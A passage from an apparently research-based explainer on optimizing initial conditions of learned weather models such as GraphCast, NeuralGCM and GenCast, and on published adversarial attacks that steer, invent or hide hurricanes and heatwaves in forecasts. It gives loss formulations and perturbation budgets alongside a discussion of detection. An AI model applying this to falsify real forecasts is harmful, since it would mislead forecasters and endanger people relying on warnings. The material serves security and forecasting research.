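Optimization can recover the state of the real atmosphere under the right conditions. In *Long-window 4DVar for reanalysis using a differentiable weather model*, Hakim, Whitaker and colleagues (2026) fitted NeuralGCM to surface pressure measurements instead of ERA5. They used 6,000 to 12,000 readings every three hours from land stations, ships and buoys, and no measurements from higher in the atmosphere. For each analysis, they ran 50 rounds of optimization to find the initial condition whose forecast best matched the readings over the next two to seven days. They repeated this at six-hour steps for three months from January 2015.

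The researchers checked the result against ERA5, which also uses data from satellites, aircraft and balloons. With a four-day window, the typical error in Z500 was lowest a day into the window, at 10.65 m. This was 55% smaller than the 23.92 m error of the Twentieth Century Reanalysis, which uses the same pressure readings with a different method. Part of the advantage comes from using later observations, but the error was still 38% smaller at the end of the window, when no later observations were available.

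The optimization therefore used surface readings to infer the state of the air several kilometres up. This worked only because the model's links between the surface and the air above it are largely right. As a further check, the large-scale pattern of water vapour still resembled ERA5's after three months, even though the optimization did not adjust water vapour.

This is good evidence that the method can correct a starting state, but the case differs from Vonich and Hakim's in two ways. An analysis based only on surface pressure has far more error to correct than ERA5 does. The windows were also much shorter, and the analyses became slightly worse when the windows were longer than four days. Hakim and colleagues suspect that model error matters more in longer windows, or that the optimization fits the large errors at the end of the window and so fits the beginning less well. Vonich and Hakim's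 windows last 10 to 32 days, so both problems should be worse there.

### The Pangu-Weather test on 732 dates

In the heatwave study, Pangu-Weather improved about as much as GraphCast, but that study covered only one forecast. Vonich and Hakim later ran Pangu-Weather from all 732 initial conditions that they had optimized for 2020. On day 4, the squared error was on average 62% lower than in the control forecasts for GraphCast, but only 21% lower for Pangu-Weather. Taking square roots, the errors were about 38% and 11% smaller. Pangu-Weather improved most on day 4. Its forecasts were better than the control on average throughout the 14-day window, but some individual forecasts were worse.

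Vonich and Hakim suggest several reasons why even a true correction might help Pangu-Weather less:

- Pangu-Weather can use only one of the two input states that the optimization adjusts.
- Pangu-Weather has no inputs for vertical wind or rainfall, so it ignores the changes to them.
- The optimized state has to be interpolated from a one-degree grid to Pangu-Weather's quarter-degree grid.
- Pangu-Weather has faults of its own, which a better starting state does not remove.

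Interpolation probably explains little, because Vonich and Hakim also interpolated the control forecasts' initial conditions from one degree. The missing inputs are not a complete explanation either, because Pangu-Weather does receive the horizontal wind. Vertical wind depends closely on horizontal wind, since air that flows together near the ground has to rise.

The missing input state could matter more, because the difference between the two states gives GraphCast information about how the weather is changing. But the real atmosphere's future depends on its present state, so if the optimization had mainly made that state more accurate, most of the benefit should have carried over to a model that takes only the present state as input. A benefit that depends on having both states is at least partly a result of GraphCast's design.

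These handicaps should also make Pangu-Weather's gains smaller without turning them into losses. In their November 2026 study, Vonich and Hakim found that running the optimization long enough can start to make Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse while GraphCast's continue to improve. A simpler explanation for this than missing information is that the later rounds increasingly fit GraphCast's own behaviour.

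### Adjusting the model instead of the start

The November study also asked whether changing the model could improve the forecast as much as changing the initial condition. Retraining all 36.7 million of GraphCast's weights for each forecast would give the optimization enormous freedom, so Vonich and Hakim used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of adjusting large language models. LoRA leaves each original matrix of weights, **W**, unchanged and adds a simple correction:

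**W**′ = **W** + (*α*/√*r*) **BA**

Here **B** is a tall, narrow matrix with *r* columns, and **A** is a short, wide matrix with *r* rows. The rank, *r*, limits how complicated the correction can be, and *α* is a fixed scaling factor. At rank 1, **B** is a single column and **A** a single row, and each entry of the correction is the product of one number from each. A matrix with 1,024 rows and 512 columns has 524,288 entries, but a rank-1 correction to it needs only 1,024 + 512 = 1,536 numbers. **B** starts at zero, so the optimization begins with the unmodified GraphCast.

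Vonich and Hakim applied LoRA to up to 64 matrices in the central part of the network. They kept the initial condition fixed at ERA5 and minimized the same loss as before, separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. The table compares the results over the ten-day forecast.

| What the optimization could change | Adjustable numbers | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | 10.8 million | 79% |
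| Model, with one correction for all ten days | About 180,000 | 76% |
| Initial condition and model together | About 11 million | 80% |
| Model, with a new correction each day | 1.8 million | 87% |

Changing the model works almost as well as changing the initial condition and uses about a sixtieth as many adjustable numbers. Even the smallest correction, with 1,536 numbers in a single matrix, cut the loss on day 10 by 71%, though it made the forecast slightly worse at six hours.

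The altered weights are too few to describe the errors of a global analysis. Changing them probably works for the same reason that small changes to the initial condition do. A slightly altered model produces a slightly different state after the first six hours, and the difference then grows as the simulated weather evolves. The altered weights also act at each of the 40 steps.

Adjusting both the initial condition and the model removed only one percentage point more of the loss than adjusting the initial condition alone. If the two were responsible for separate parts of the loss, adjusting both should have removed much more than adjusting either one. The two kinds of change therefore remove largely the same error, and we cannot tell from the improvement alone whether that error came from the initial condition or the model.

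An error in the initial condition is present from the first day, while a model error builds up, so the early part of the forecast could in principle distinguish the two. GraphCast's loss includes every six-hour step, but this was not enough to separate them. Vonich and Hakim ran the joint optimization with 11 settings, which divided the correction differently between the model and the initial condition. The typical error in Z500 over the ten days fell by 74% when nearly all of the correction went into the model, by 77% when nearly all of it went into the initial condition, and by about 80% with the settings in the middle.

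In the same experiment, the benefit of changing the initial condition carried over only partly to Pangu-Weather. At the middle setting, the initial condition alone improved GraphCast's Z500 forecasts by 29% and Pangu-Weather's by 8%. At the setting that relied on the initial condition, GraphCast's improvement rose to 75%, but Pangu-Weather's rose only to 13%.

Vonich and Hakim had expected Pangu-Weather to do best with intermediate changes to the initial condition, where LoRA could absorb GraphCast's faults and leave the initial condition cleaner. This happened only on the first two days. From day 3, Pangu-Weather did best with the largest changes. Part of those changes helped Pangu-Weather, but much of them helped only GraphCast.

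### Pangu-Weather as a referee

Vonich and Hakim could not separate the two kinds of error using GraphCast's forecasts, so they added Pangu-Weather to the optimization. In each round, the software generates a change to the initial condition and a LoRA change to GraphCast. It then runs Pangu-Weather for ten days from the changed initial condition and adds up the typical Z500 errors for each day. If both models' forecasts have improved, the software keeps the change to the initial condition. If only GraphCast's has improved, it keeps the LoRA change instead. Otherwise, it keeps neither.

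This rule is called a gate. Pangu-Weather never receives the LoRA change, so improvements specific to GraphCast can go into that change instead of the initial condition. The optimization ran for 200 rounds with a five-day window and 200 more with a ten-day window. In the first 200, the software changed the initial condition in 17% of rounds and GraphCast in 45%. In the second 200, the shares fell to 10% and 22%, and for most dates, almost no further change eventually improved Pangu-Weather's forecast.

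The gate greatly reduced the difference between the two models. Without it, the optimized initial condition cut GraphCast's typical Z500 error by 79% over ten days and Pangu-Weather's by 14%. With the gate, the reductions were 31% and 21%. The average gap shrank from 64 percentage points to 10. (Pangu-Weather's 21% on day 4 in the 2020 test is a different measure, since it refers to squared error.)

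GraphCast kept the rest of its improvement. The gated initial condition and the LoRA change together reduced its error by 75%. Vonich and Hakim interpret this as model error moving from the initial condition to the model correction, where it belongs.

The results fit that interpretation but don't establish it. The LoRA change helps little without its matching initial condition. It reduced the error of a forecast from unaltered ERA5 by 7% on the first day but increased it by 9% on day 5. Correcting a genuine fault in GraphCast should improve forecasts from any reasonable starting state. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that the LoRA change may instead correct a fault that appears only in certain weather, or may overfit.

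Pangu-Weather's improvement from 14% to 21% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the gate accepts changes that reduce Pangu-Weather's Z500 error, and the researchers then use the same error to measure the improvement. An independent test would use a third model. On half of the dates, stopping the ungated optimization at the best moment for Pangu-Weather gave it a better forecast than the gated optimization did. Much of the gate's benefit may therefore come from stopping the changes to the initial condition early.

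That would make sense, because the early rounds of optimization mostly change growing patterns, which are likely to matter in any model, while later rounds make finer adjustments that suit only one model.

The gate cannot detect a fault that both models share, such as one learned from ERA5. It may also reject some real corrections. If an error in ERA5 offsets one of Pangu-Weather's faults, correcting that error makes Pangu-Weather's forecast worse. Part of the remaining 10-point gap may also have a harmless cause, because Pangu-Weather's control forecasts had a typical Z500 error 14 m lower than GraphCast's, which left less to improve.

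### Noise that vanishes before the loss can count it

Some of the change to the initial condition is small-scale noise that GraphCast damps before it can affect the loss. This noise neither corrects the initial state nor exploits the model.

The November study penalizes this noise by comparing the change at each grid point with the changes at its four neighbours. The software adds up the neighbours' changes, subtracts four times the change at the point itself, and squares the result. If all five points warm by 0.1 K, the penalty is zero. If the middle point warms by 0.1 K and its neighbours cool by 0.1 K, the result before squaring is −0.8, and the penalty is large for such a small change.

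Hakim and colleagues had the same problem with NeuralGCM and used a different penalty, which discourages initial conditions that change abruptly in the first time step. The error in their analyses still dropped sharply at the start of each window as the remaining noise died out. This is one reason their most accurate state came a day into the window.

Vonich and Hakim attribute the noise to learned models being "potent denoisers", and cite *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026). That study supports the description for some models more than for others. Lehmann and colleagues gave several models inputs with added random noise as large as each variable's normal variation. SFNO and another learned model, Aurora, turned the noisy input back into realistic weather, and Aurora also did so when it started from a picture of a cat. Pangu-Weather reduced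 the noise but drifted into unrealistic states. GraphCast's error soon began to grow exponentially.

The noise in an optimized initial condition is far weaker than that, and Vonich and Hakim's test showed that GraphCast does damp weak noise. The description therefore holds for GraphCast only when the noise is weak.

Noise could also have contributed to Pangu-Weather's poor results in 2020, when Vonich and Hakim did not yet use a penalty, and this would not imply that the changes exploit the model. But noise is unlikely to be the main reason, because even with the penalty, the 2017 initial conditions improved Pangu-Weather's Z500 forecasts by no more than 13% in the experiment with 11 settings.

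### Is this an adversarial attack?

An adversarial attack is a small, calculated change to a neural network's input that makes the output wrong. The standard example is a picture altered so slightly that people don't notice, but the network misclassifies it. Attackers often find the change by freezing the weights and following the gradient with respect to the input, as Vonich and Hakim do. In their 2026 study of longer forecasts, Vonich and Hakim ask whether their optimization could be such an attack, and give several reasons for thinking it is not.

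Their first reason is that attackers maximize the loss, while they minimize it. This is true only of attacks that aim for any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular answer, *y*\*, and looks for the change *δ* that minimizes

*L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*\*)

where *f* is the network and *x* the original input. If *f* is GraphCast, *x* is the ERA5 initial condition and *y*\* is the weather that followed, this is Vonich and Hakim's calculation. The only difference is that their target is true. A true target does make an honest solution more likely, because the real atmosphere reached that weather from a state close to ERA5. But the optimization has no way of preferring the honest solution to another that fits as well.

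Vonich and Hakim also point out that the loss always stops falling at a similar level, even with ten times as many rounds. This shows that GraphCast cannot be made to produce arbitrary sequences of weather maps. However, an optimization can reliably settle on a wrong answer, and the level at which the loss stops falling depends on what the optimization is allowed to change. Allowing a separate LoRA correction for each day lowered the remaining loss from about 20% of the control's to 13%. That level therefore reflects the limits of the method and the model, and some analysis error may remain when the loss reaches it.

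Another reply is that one initial condition has to produce 56 consecutive weather maps over 14 days, whereas an attack on an image classifier has to change only one label. This is a better argument, because a meaningless trick would be unlikely to keep working for so long. But the maps are not independent tests, since weather changes gradually. Once a forecast is close to the real weather, GraphCast's general skill keeps it close for a while. The LoRA results weaken the argument further, because the correction with only 1,536 numbers also improved a long series of maps without changing the initial condition.

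The last reply is that the changes have a physical structure. Vonich and Hakim base this on the average of all their changes, which strengthens the Hadley circulation. But adding that average to the initial conditions lowered the loss by only 1–2%, so its structure is weak evidence about the changes that produce most of the reduction in loss.

Studies of individual forecasts are more relevant. In Doyle and Lloveras's five-day GraphCast forecast of Storm Pedro, the optimized change leaned upstream with height, against the increase of wind with altitude, as the patterns from adjoint models do. This shape allows a disturbance to draw energy from the surrounding flow. The change then grew by taking energy from the contrast between warm and cold air and spread along the jet stream as a group of waves, as real weather systems do.

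Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, found less realistic behaviour over a single six-hour step. They changed the wind at one point in a jet stream and calculated the response in GraphCast and in the physics-based model MPAS-A. Both models responded downstream, but only GraphCast kept a strong signal at the original point. GraphCast's gradient with respect to temperature was almost entirely confined to that point, while MPAS-A's extended upstream. GraphCast was also about ten times as sensitive to humidity as MPAS-A.

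The comparison is not entirely fair to GraphCast. The adjoint of MPAS-A leaves out processes such as convection, so its sensitivity to humidity may be too low. The signal at the original point may come from GraphCast's design, since the network calculates a six-hour change and adds it to the current state. Some of these local faults may also matter less after many steps, which would explain why the five-day patterns look more physical. But the optimization uses the whole gradient, including any parts that are wrong.

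Even a physical structure would not settle whether the changes correct the initial state, because a disturbance can be physically plausible without having been present in the atmosphere that day. The increments that strengthened or weakened Xynthia in COAMPS grew through well-understood physical processes, but they were not corrections.

The comparison with image classifiers is also limited. A classifier that changes its answer when a picture of a cat is slightly altered is wrong, because the picture still shows a cat. But the real atmosphere does respond strongly to small changes, so a large change in the forecast is not in itself a sign of a fault. The optimized changes would be an attack in the usual sense only if GraphCast responded to them in a way that the atmosphere would not. Running them in Pangu-Weather tests this only in part, because adversarial changes sometimes work on several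 networks, as Vonich and Hakim note. They suggest running the optimized initial conditions in a physics-based model, which would be a more independent test.

### How much of the gain is real correction?

The experiments with Pangu-Weather give a rough estimate of how much of GraphCast's improvement carries over to another model. On day 4 in 2020, Pangu-Weather's typical error fell by 11% and GraphCast's by 38%, so about 30% of the improvement carried over. Over ten days in 2017, the corresponding figures for Z500 were 14% and 79%, so about 18% carried over. The gate gives a third estimate. The changes that passed the Pangu-Weather gate gave GraphCast a 31% improvement, about 40% of the 79% improvement without the gate.

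Real correction of the initial condition may therefore account for between a fifth and two-fifths of GraphCast's gain, though these limits are not firm. Pangu-Weather's missing inputs and smaller initial error bias the first two estimates low, while faults that the two models share bias all three high. The effects of the initial condition and the model correction are also not additive, so the gain can't be divided exactly between them.

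The remaining three-fifths to four-fifths of the gain seems specific to GraphCast. Some of it probably compensates for the model's systematic errors, and some probably fits the details of one stretch of weather, but the proportions are unknown. The changes are broad in scale and grow in a physical way, so meaningless patterns that exploit the network explain little of the effect. Still, most of the gain comes from fitting the input to GraphCast rather than from describing the atmosphere more accurately, and in that respect the method resembles a targeted attack.

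## Can the same method produce a forecast of an event that did not happen?

Yes, researchers have used the method to turn forecasts of hurricanes that missed the US East Coast into forecasts of a direct hit, and to remove a real cyclone from a forecast that had correctly predicted it. Most wanted to study rare weather, but one team set out to show that someone could deceive forecasters.

### Only the target changes

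Let *f* be the weather model, *x* the original initial condition and *δ* the change to it. The two aims differ in a single term:

| Aim | Quantity to minimize |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the weather that occurred | ‖*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *y*(observed)‖² |
| Produce weather of one's choice | ‖*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *y*(chosen)‖² |

The frozen weights, the backward pass and the repeated small steps stay the same.

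A chosen target usually covers only part of the atmosphere. It can be a single number, such as the air pressure at one place and hour, or an open-ended goal, such as making a region as hot as possible. Neither kind needs a record of later weather, so the calculation can run before anyone knows the outcome, as with the increments that strengthened or weakened Xynthia.

### A hotter heatwave

In *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, researchers looked for the worst heatwave that could have struck the Pacific Northwest in June 2021. They used NeuralGCM on a 2.8-degree grid and started from ERA5 on 21 June, eight days before the peak. Their loss was

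*L* = *β* *T*(ref) / *T*(mean) + penalty

*T*(mean) is the region's average temperature near the ground over the last five days of an 11-day forecast, *T*(ref) is a fixed reference temperature, and *β* weights heat relative to the penalty. The first term keeps falling as the region gets hotter, so the loss sets no target temperature. The penalty grows with the square of the changes to the initial condition.

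After 75 rounds, the temperature peaked at 38.9 °C. The heatwave was up to 3.7 °C more intense than in the most extreme member of an ordinary 75-member ensemble. A run of only 50 rounds also produced a more intense heatwave than any member.

The largest temperature change was 5.0 K, about five times the typical maximum analysis error and six times the largest change in Vonich and Hakim's heatwave experiment. The west–east wind changed by up to 5.6 m/s. The researchers considered this acceptable because the ensemble members differed from their mean by up to 7.6 K and 12.7 m/s. But that ensemble's spread comes from random changes to the model's physics, so it is not an estimate of the possible error in the analysis.

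Part of the extra heat also occurred in the actual heatwave. NeuralGCM's ordinary forecast from eight days ahead was about 6 °C too cool at the peak, so the optimization had to add that much before it could exceed the observed temperature.

The forecast does look like a heatwave in other respects. Wind and humidity near the ground stayed within the ensemble's range, towards the low end, as expected in hot, still, dry weather. The ridge over the region strengthened as part of a larger train of ridges and troughs around the hemisphere. Repeating the optimization on a 1.4-degree grid again produced more heat than any ensemble member. The researchers recommend a further test in a conventional forecasting model, which would include the effect of dry soil that NeuralGCM leaves out.

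### Ordinary hurricanes turned into Sandy

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) tried to forecast a disaster that had not occurred, which is a larger falsehood than making a real heatwave hotter. A gray swan is an extreme event that is plausible but has not yet happened. They modeled theirs on Hurricane Sandy, which made an unusual westward turn into New Jersey in October 2012 with a central pressure of about 940 hPa.

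They began with Hurricane Fiona, which in September 2022 travelled north over the Atlantic and struck Nova Scotia. The target was a very low pressure at one grid point near the place where Sandy came ashore, 48 hours after the start. In simplified form, they minimized

*J* = (*z* − *g*)² + *α*₁*C* + *α*₂*N*

Here *z* is the forecast height of the 1,000 hPa pressure surface at that point, and *g* is the chosen height of −1,000 m, which corresponds to a sea-level pressure of roughly 890 hPa. *C* is the mean squared change to the initial temperatures. *N* measures how abruptly the pressure heights change in the first hour, and including it reduces the short-lived noise that otherwise builds up during optimization. The user chooses the weights *α*₁ and *α*₂.

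In the first 100 to 200 of 1,000 rounds, the predicted storm moved from Nova Scotia to the target. The remaining rounds deepened it. The original forecast had a storm of 976 hPa near Nova Scotia, and the optimized one had a storm of 919 hPa off the mid-Atlantic coast, well below Sandy's pressure. Hakim and Agrawal then applied the same settings to four other hurricanes:

| Hurricane | Days from start to target | Lowest pressure, original forecast | Lowest pressure, optimized forecast |
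|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona (2022) | 2 | 976 hPa | 919 hPa |
| Lee (2023) | 3 | 985 hPa | 929 hPa |
| Humberto (2019) | 4 | 984 hPa | 936 hPa |
| Maria (2017) | 3 | 989 hPa | 930 hPa |
| Gonzalo (2014) | 2 | 986 hPa | 922 hPa |

All five became stronger than Sandy and reached the chosen stretch of coast.

Most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane. When Hakim and Agrawal altered only the area around Fiona, the storm moved north a little later but otherwise much as before. When they altered only the rest of the atmosphere, they got a 954 hPa storm much like the one produced by all the changes together. The important change weakened a trough in the jet stream and shifted it slightly west in the initial conditions. Two days later, the trough and the hurricane merged into a single deep storm.

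The result depends on how strongly the loss penalizes changes to the initial conditions. With no penalty, the storm's pressure fell to 896 hPa. Multiplying the penalty by five gave a storm of 940 hPa, about as deep as Sandy, and multiplying it by ten gave 950 hPa. Starting the forecast 24 hours before the target time worked almost as well as starting it 48 hours before, but starting it only 12 hours before produced two storms, one at the target location and one near Fiona's original track.

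To test whether Fiona could really have done this, Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 random changes to the initial temperatures. Over part of the Atlantic, these had about the same mean squared size as the optimized change. None produced a storm remotely like the one in the optimized forecast in position or strength. The outcome may be possible, but an ordinary ensemble of that size would give no sign of it.

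They also compared the trough with weather-balloon records. About 5.5 km up, its coldest air reached −22 °C just as the storm began to deepen rapidly. At Wallops Island, Virginia, the record low for that date and hour is −21 °C, in measurements since 1963. At Sterling, also in Virginia, the record lows for two nearby times are −20 °C and −23 °C. So the false forecast needed a trough about as cold as any observed there at that time of year.

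The optimized initial condition also produced the storm in two finer versions of NeuralGCM, with pressures of 927 and 929 hPa and a position within one coarse grid cell of that in the coarse model. This is a better test than rerunning the same model because each version has its own separately trained network. But the versions share a design, and none resolves the core of a hurricane. In the coarse model, Fiona started at 987 hPa, while the real storm was at 930–935 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal say the unresolved core may be why the surroundings seem to matter so much, and they want the test repeated in a detailed physics-based model.

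### Typhoon Chanthu

*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* ran that test for a different kind of false forecast. For each of 12 cyclones, including Typhoon Chanthu, it used FuXi to compute the most damaging change to the initial conditions, then tested that change in the physics-based model WRF.

The researchers limited the change to the initial conditions to an energy of 0.4 m²/s², which they consider close to that of analysis error. The typical change would be about 0.9 m/s if all of that energy went into wind, or about 0.5 K if it all went into temperature. They altered nothing below the 925 hPa level.

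Before the change, both models forecast Chanthu's track to within 100 km for all five days. The real typhoon passed south of Taiwan and curved north. After the change, both models forecast that it would move west towards southern China, and by day 5 the predicted position had shifted by more than 1,400 km. A change with a quarter of the energy shifted the predicted position by less than 400 km, while one with twice the energy shifted it by about 1,600 km. When more energy was allowed, the optimization spread its changes further from the typhoon, into the weather systems over western China that would later help to steer it.

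The agreement between the two models suggests that the false forecast came from real sensitivity of the weather, but it doesn't show that the researchers could have put Chanthu's forecast landfall anywhere they liked. Their loss rewarded any large difference from the original forecast around the typhoon's expected position, and the optimization happened to produce a landfall in southern China. Choosing the landfall would have required a loss like the one for Fiona, though someone who only wants a warning to go to the wrong place wouldn't need to choose it.

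### Histories that end in a known disaster

In *Extremes on Rewind*, Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026) also generated weather that never happened, but they used a diffusion model instead of taking gradient steps on an initial condition. A diffusion model is a network that turns random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in stages. Their model, cBottle-video, generates 12 global weather maps at once, covering 66 hours. A user can fix any of the maps, and the model fills in the others.

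Lin and colleagues fixed the last map to ERA5's record of a real disaster and generated 1,000 possible histories for each of three events. Here the ending is true and the beginning is invented. In histories ending with Sandy's landfall, the storm typically started about 440 km from where it really had been. Hurricane Ian crossed Florida in 2022 before it hit South Carolina. When the researchers fixed only the South Carolina landfall, 85% of the histories took the storm through Florida first and 10% bypassed the state. (The tracking software could not find a storm at the start of the rest.)

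Many of these histories may be physically impossible. For the 2021 heatwave, all 1,000 began too warm and stayed warm, whereas the real heat built up quickly. The wind also matched the pressure pattern less well in maps further from the fixed one. In a deliberately absurd test, the researchers fixed the first map to a Texas heatwave in August 2011 and the last to the Texas freeze of February 2021. The model linked the two across a 66-hour sequence with no sign that anything was wrong. Lin and colleagues therefore want to run a physics-based model forward from the invented beginnings to check that they lead to the disaster.

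A more basic drawback of this approach for manipulating forecasts is that most of the initial conditions it invents differ far too much from the forecaster's analysis of the present weather to pass as the same state. Gradient optimization starts from that analysis and can stay close to it.

### False extremes in GenCast

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) approached the problem as computer-security researchers. They attacked GenCast, a diffusion model from Google that produces an ensemble of forecasts in 12-hour steps. They changed the gridded ERA5 analysis from which GenCast starts, not the raw observations assimilated to produce it, so the paper's title is slightly misleading.

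The researchers chose 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, and a random time in 2022 for each. Then they tried to make GenCast predict extreme wind, heat or rain there two days ahead. A value counted as extreme if it differed from the seasonal average by more than a threshold based on each year's largest departures. They averaged this threshold over the globe, so it is the same for every city.

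| Forecast quantity | Noise level at which the average forecast became extreme | Average increase at the highest noise level, 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Wind 10 m above ground | About 0.08% | 30.7 m/s |
| Temperature 2 m above ground | About 0.08% | 24.6 °C |
| Rain in 12 hours | Below 0.05% | 221 mm |

An extra 30.7 m/s is 111 km/h, close to the wind speed of a weak hurricane. Places further from the equator needed somewhat larger changes, but still less than the maximum. Two earlier methods of attacking diffusion models, allowed changes of the same size, never reached the thresholds for wind or rain, so a tiny change works only if the attacker calculates it well.

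### What the percentages measure

For each variable, the changes must average zero over the grid, and their standard deviation can be at most 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation. The team estimated the background error by comparing GenCast's 12-hour forecasts with ERA5. If the standard deviation of that error is 1 K for some temperature, the typical change to that temperature is at most 0.0025 K.

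Imgrund and colleagues chose this limit to represent an attacker who controls one satellite. About 100 weather satellites supply data to ECMWF, so an average one would account for roughly 1% of the total observation error, and they set the limit well below that to be cautious. The conversion is rough, and they did not check it by passing false satellite data through an assimilation system.

According to the abstract, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the percentages in the experiments are noise levels, not the share of values changed. On average, a noise level under 0.1% was enough to create a false extreme of any of the three kinds. The method sets no limit on how many of the grid's values it alters.

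The limit also applies to the grid as a whole, so changes in one area can be larger if those elsewhere are smaller. If an attacker altered only one grid point in 100, the changes there could be ten times as large, or 2.5% of the background error. If the attacker used the whole allowance for one variable on a single point of the 65,160, the change there would be √65,160, or about 255, times as large, but still only 64% of the typical background error. All of these changes are much smaller than those in the other experiments.

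Some arithmetic shows how so little can do so much. Suppose that a million input values each affect the temperature forecast for one city, and that raising any of them by one unit changes the forecast by 0.01 °C. Changing each by 0.002 units in the right direction moves the forecast by

1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 20 °C

If the same changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel and move it by about 0.02 °C. Image classifiers are vulnerable to tiny changes for the same reason.

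This explains how a network can respond so strongly, but the atmosphere may not do the same. The sample of cities includes Ho Chi Minh City, where a day 24.6 °C hotter than normal would exceed 50 °C. No air that hot exists within two days' travel of the city. An average increase of this size, across cities in all climates and on random dates, suggests that the larger changes depend on faults in GenCast as well as real sensitivity. Running the altered states in a physics-based model, as the FuXi researchers did for Chanthu, would show how much of the effect also appears there.

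### Hiding and moving real events

Hiding a real disaster from a forecast could do more harm than adding a false one. Imgrund and colleagues tried to remove three past events that GenCast had predicted correctly. They altered the starting state two and a half days before each event's peak and kept to the 0.25% limit.

The first was Cyclone Amphan, which brought floods to Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020. The altered forecast had no rain in the target region. The maps leading up to it showed a believable sequence in which the storm dropped its rain over the sea and weakened before reaching land.

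The second was the European heatwave of 2006. The team targeted only its eastern part, but the extreme heat also disappeared from the forecast for neighbouring areas. The forecast was too cold, with temperatures of 5–10 °C around the North Sea, which would look odd during a heatwave. They suggest that aiming for a specific mild temperature, instead of the lowest possible one, would avoid this.

The researchers tried to move the forecast landfall of Hurricane Katrina, which devastated New Orleans in 2005. They optimized the initial conditions to minimize the predicted wind at the real landfall site and maximize it at another point on the coast. The predicted track turned away from New Orleans and ended at the chosen point. Although the loss contained only wind, the centre of low pressure also moved, so GenCast had shifted the whole storm.

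These three cases were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often the method would succeed in hiding a disaster. They do show that a false forecast can look realistic, since the sequence of maps for Amphan, at least, had no obvious signs of being false.

### Detection and later work

Imgrund and colleagues also tested whether a defender could detect the altered starting states. Even under conditions they call theoretically ideal, the detection rate stayed below 3.1%. A low rate is unsurprising for any test based on the amount of noise, because adding independent noise at 0.25% of the existing level raises the total by only about three parts in a million. They conclude that forecasting centres should delay large-scale use of learned models unless they can fully trust their data sources.

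A defender could examine the forecast instead of the starting state. Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, followed up the work with a version of GraphCast on a quarter-degree grid. They could control the tracks of tropical cyclones effectively, but the altered forecasts lacked realistic contrasts in temperature, wind and pressure height. Learned models already tend to blur such features, and the attacks made the blurring worse, even in a version of GraphCast that other researchers had retrained to keep more fine detail.

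So a forecaster may be able to detect a steered forecast because it looks too smooth, but would have to distinguish this from the blurring that learned models produce anyway. Froelich and Engelke regard the smoothness as a shortcoming because they want realistic synthetic cyclones for research. They are working on ways to overcome it, which an attacker could also use.

Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) take a calmer view than the Berlin team in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for an EU programme that ECMWF helps to run. They write that nobody has observed such attacks on working forecasting systems, and that an attack would take substantial expertise and sustained effort. They recommend monitoring for anomalies, running test attacks and training models on altered inputs, rather than a delay. These practical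 obstacles do not affect whether a model will produce the false forecast once someone has changed its input.

### Is a true target easier to reach than a false one?

The real atmosphere reached a true target from a state close to the analysis, so if the model is accurate enough, some small change to the analysis should lead there too. An invented outcome may not be reachable this way. Fiona's optimized storm stopped about 30 hPa short of its target under the standard penalty, and got close only when Hakim and Agrawal removed the penalty.

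On the other hand, the true targets were far more demanding. For a ten-day forecast, Vonich and Hakim tried to match GraphCast's output to 40 global weather maps, or about 216 million numbers, whereas Hakim and Agrawal targeted a single number. Many of the 216 million numbers are closely related, which narrows the difference, but it is still very large.

The toy example of growing and shrinking patterns shows why that matters. Moving the forecast by 2 took a change of 0.5 along the growing pattern, but 4 along a shrinking one. If the target involves only the growing pattern, the larger change isn't needed. A target for one region at one hour leaves nearly everything else in the forecast unconstrained, so the optimization doesn't have to match features that would require large changes to the initial conditions.

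This freedom can also expose a deception, because the rest of the forecast can go wrong in ways that attract attention, as it did around the North Sea in the 2006 case. An attacker who also wants realistic fronts and normal weather in neighbouring countries has to add those requirements to the loss, and each one narrows the search. Froelich and Engelke's results fit this, since moving a cyclone was easy but keeping its structure realistic was not.

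The result should also depend on how far the invented event is from what could really have happened. Fiona was already heading north along the coast with a trough nearby, and a modest shift in the trough was enough to bring the two together. In a month without hurricanes, no similarly modest change in the weather would produce one, so a forecast of a hurricane would have to come from the model's errors.

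The experiments don't show whether true or false targets are easier to reach, because the two kinds of target differ in almost every other way. The true targets cover the globe for ten days or more in GraphCast, while the false ones cover a single place or region, mostly two to five days ahead, in other models. A fair test would give GraphCast a false target of the same size, such as ten days of real weather from another year, with the same starting date and the same limit on changes to the initial conditions. If the loss fell by much less than it does for the true weather, that would support Vonich and Hakim's view that their optimization finds something real about the atmosphere. If it fell by nearly as much, the close fit to the true weather would be little evidence of errors in the analysis, and a false forecast for the whole globe would be about as easy to make as a true one.

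## What separates these experiments from manipulation of a working forecast?

To steer a forecast, researchers have so far edited a finished analysis on their own computers. A forecasting centre makes its analysis from a stream of new observations, replaces it a few hours later, and compares the resulting forecast with others. The step from "small changes can repair past forecasts" to "forecasts are easy to manipulate" therefore rests on five premises:

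1. A small change to the initial condition is enough.
2. An outsider can calculate which change to make.
3. The calculation does not require knowledge of the later weather.
4. The outsider can get the change into the centre's analysis.
5. The change keeps its effect despite later observations, ensembles, other models and human forecasters.

The experiments support the premises about size and hindsight, and partly support the one about outsiders. No published experiment appears to have altered an analysis by changing the observations, or traced a change through a centre's full routine.

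### Learned models in daily use

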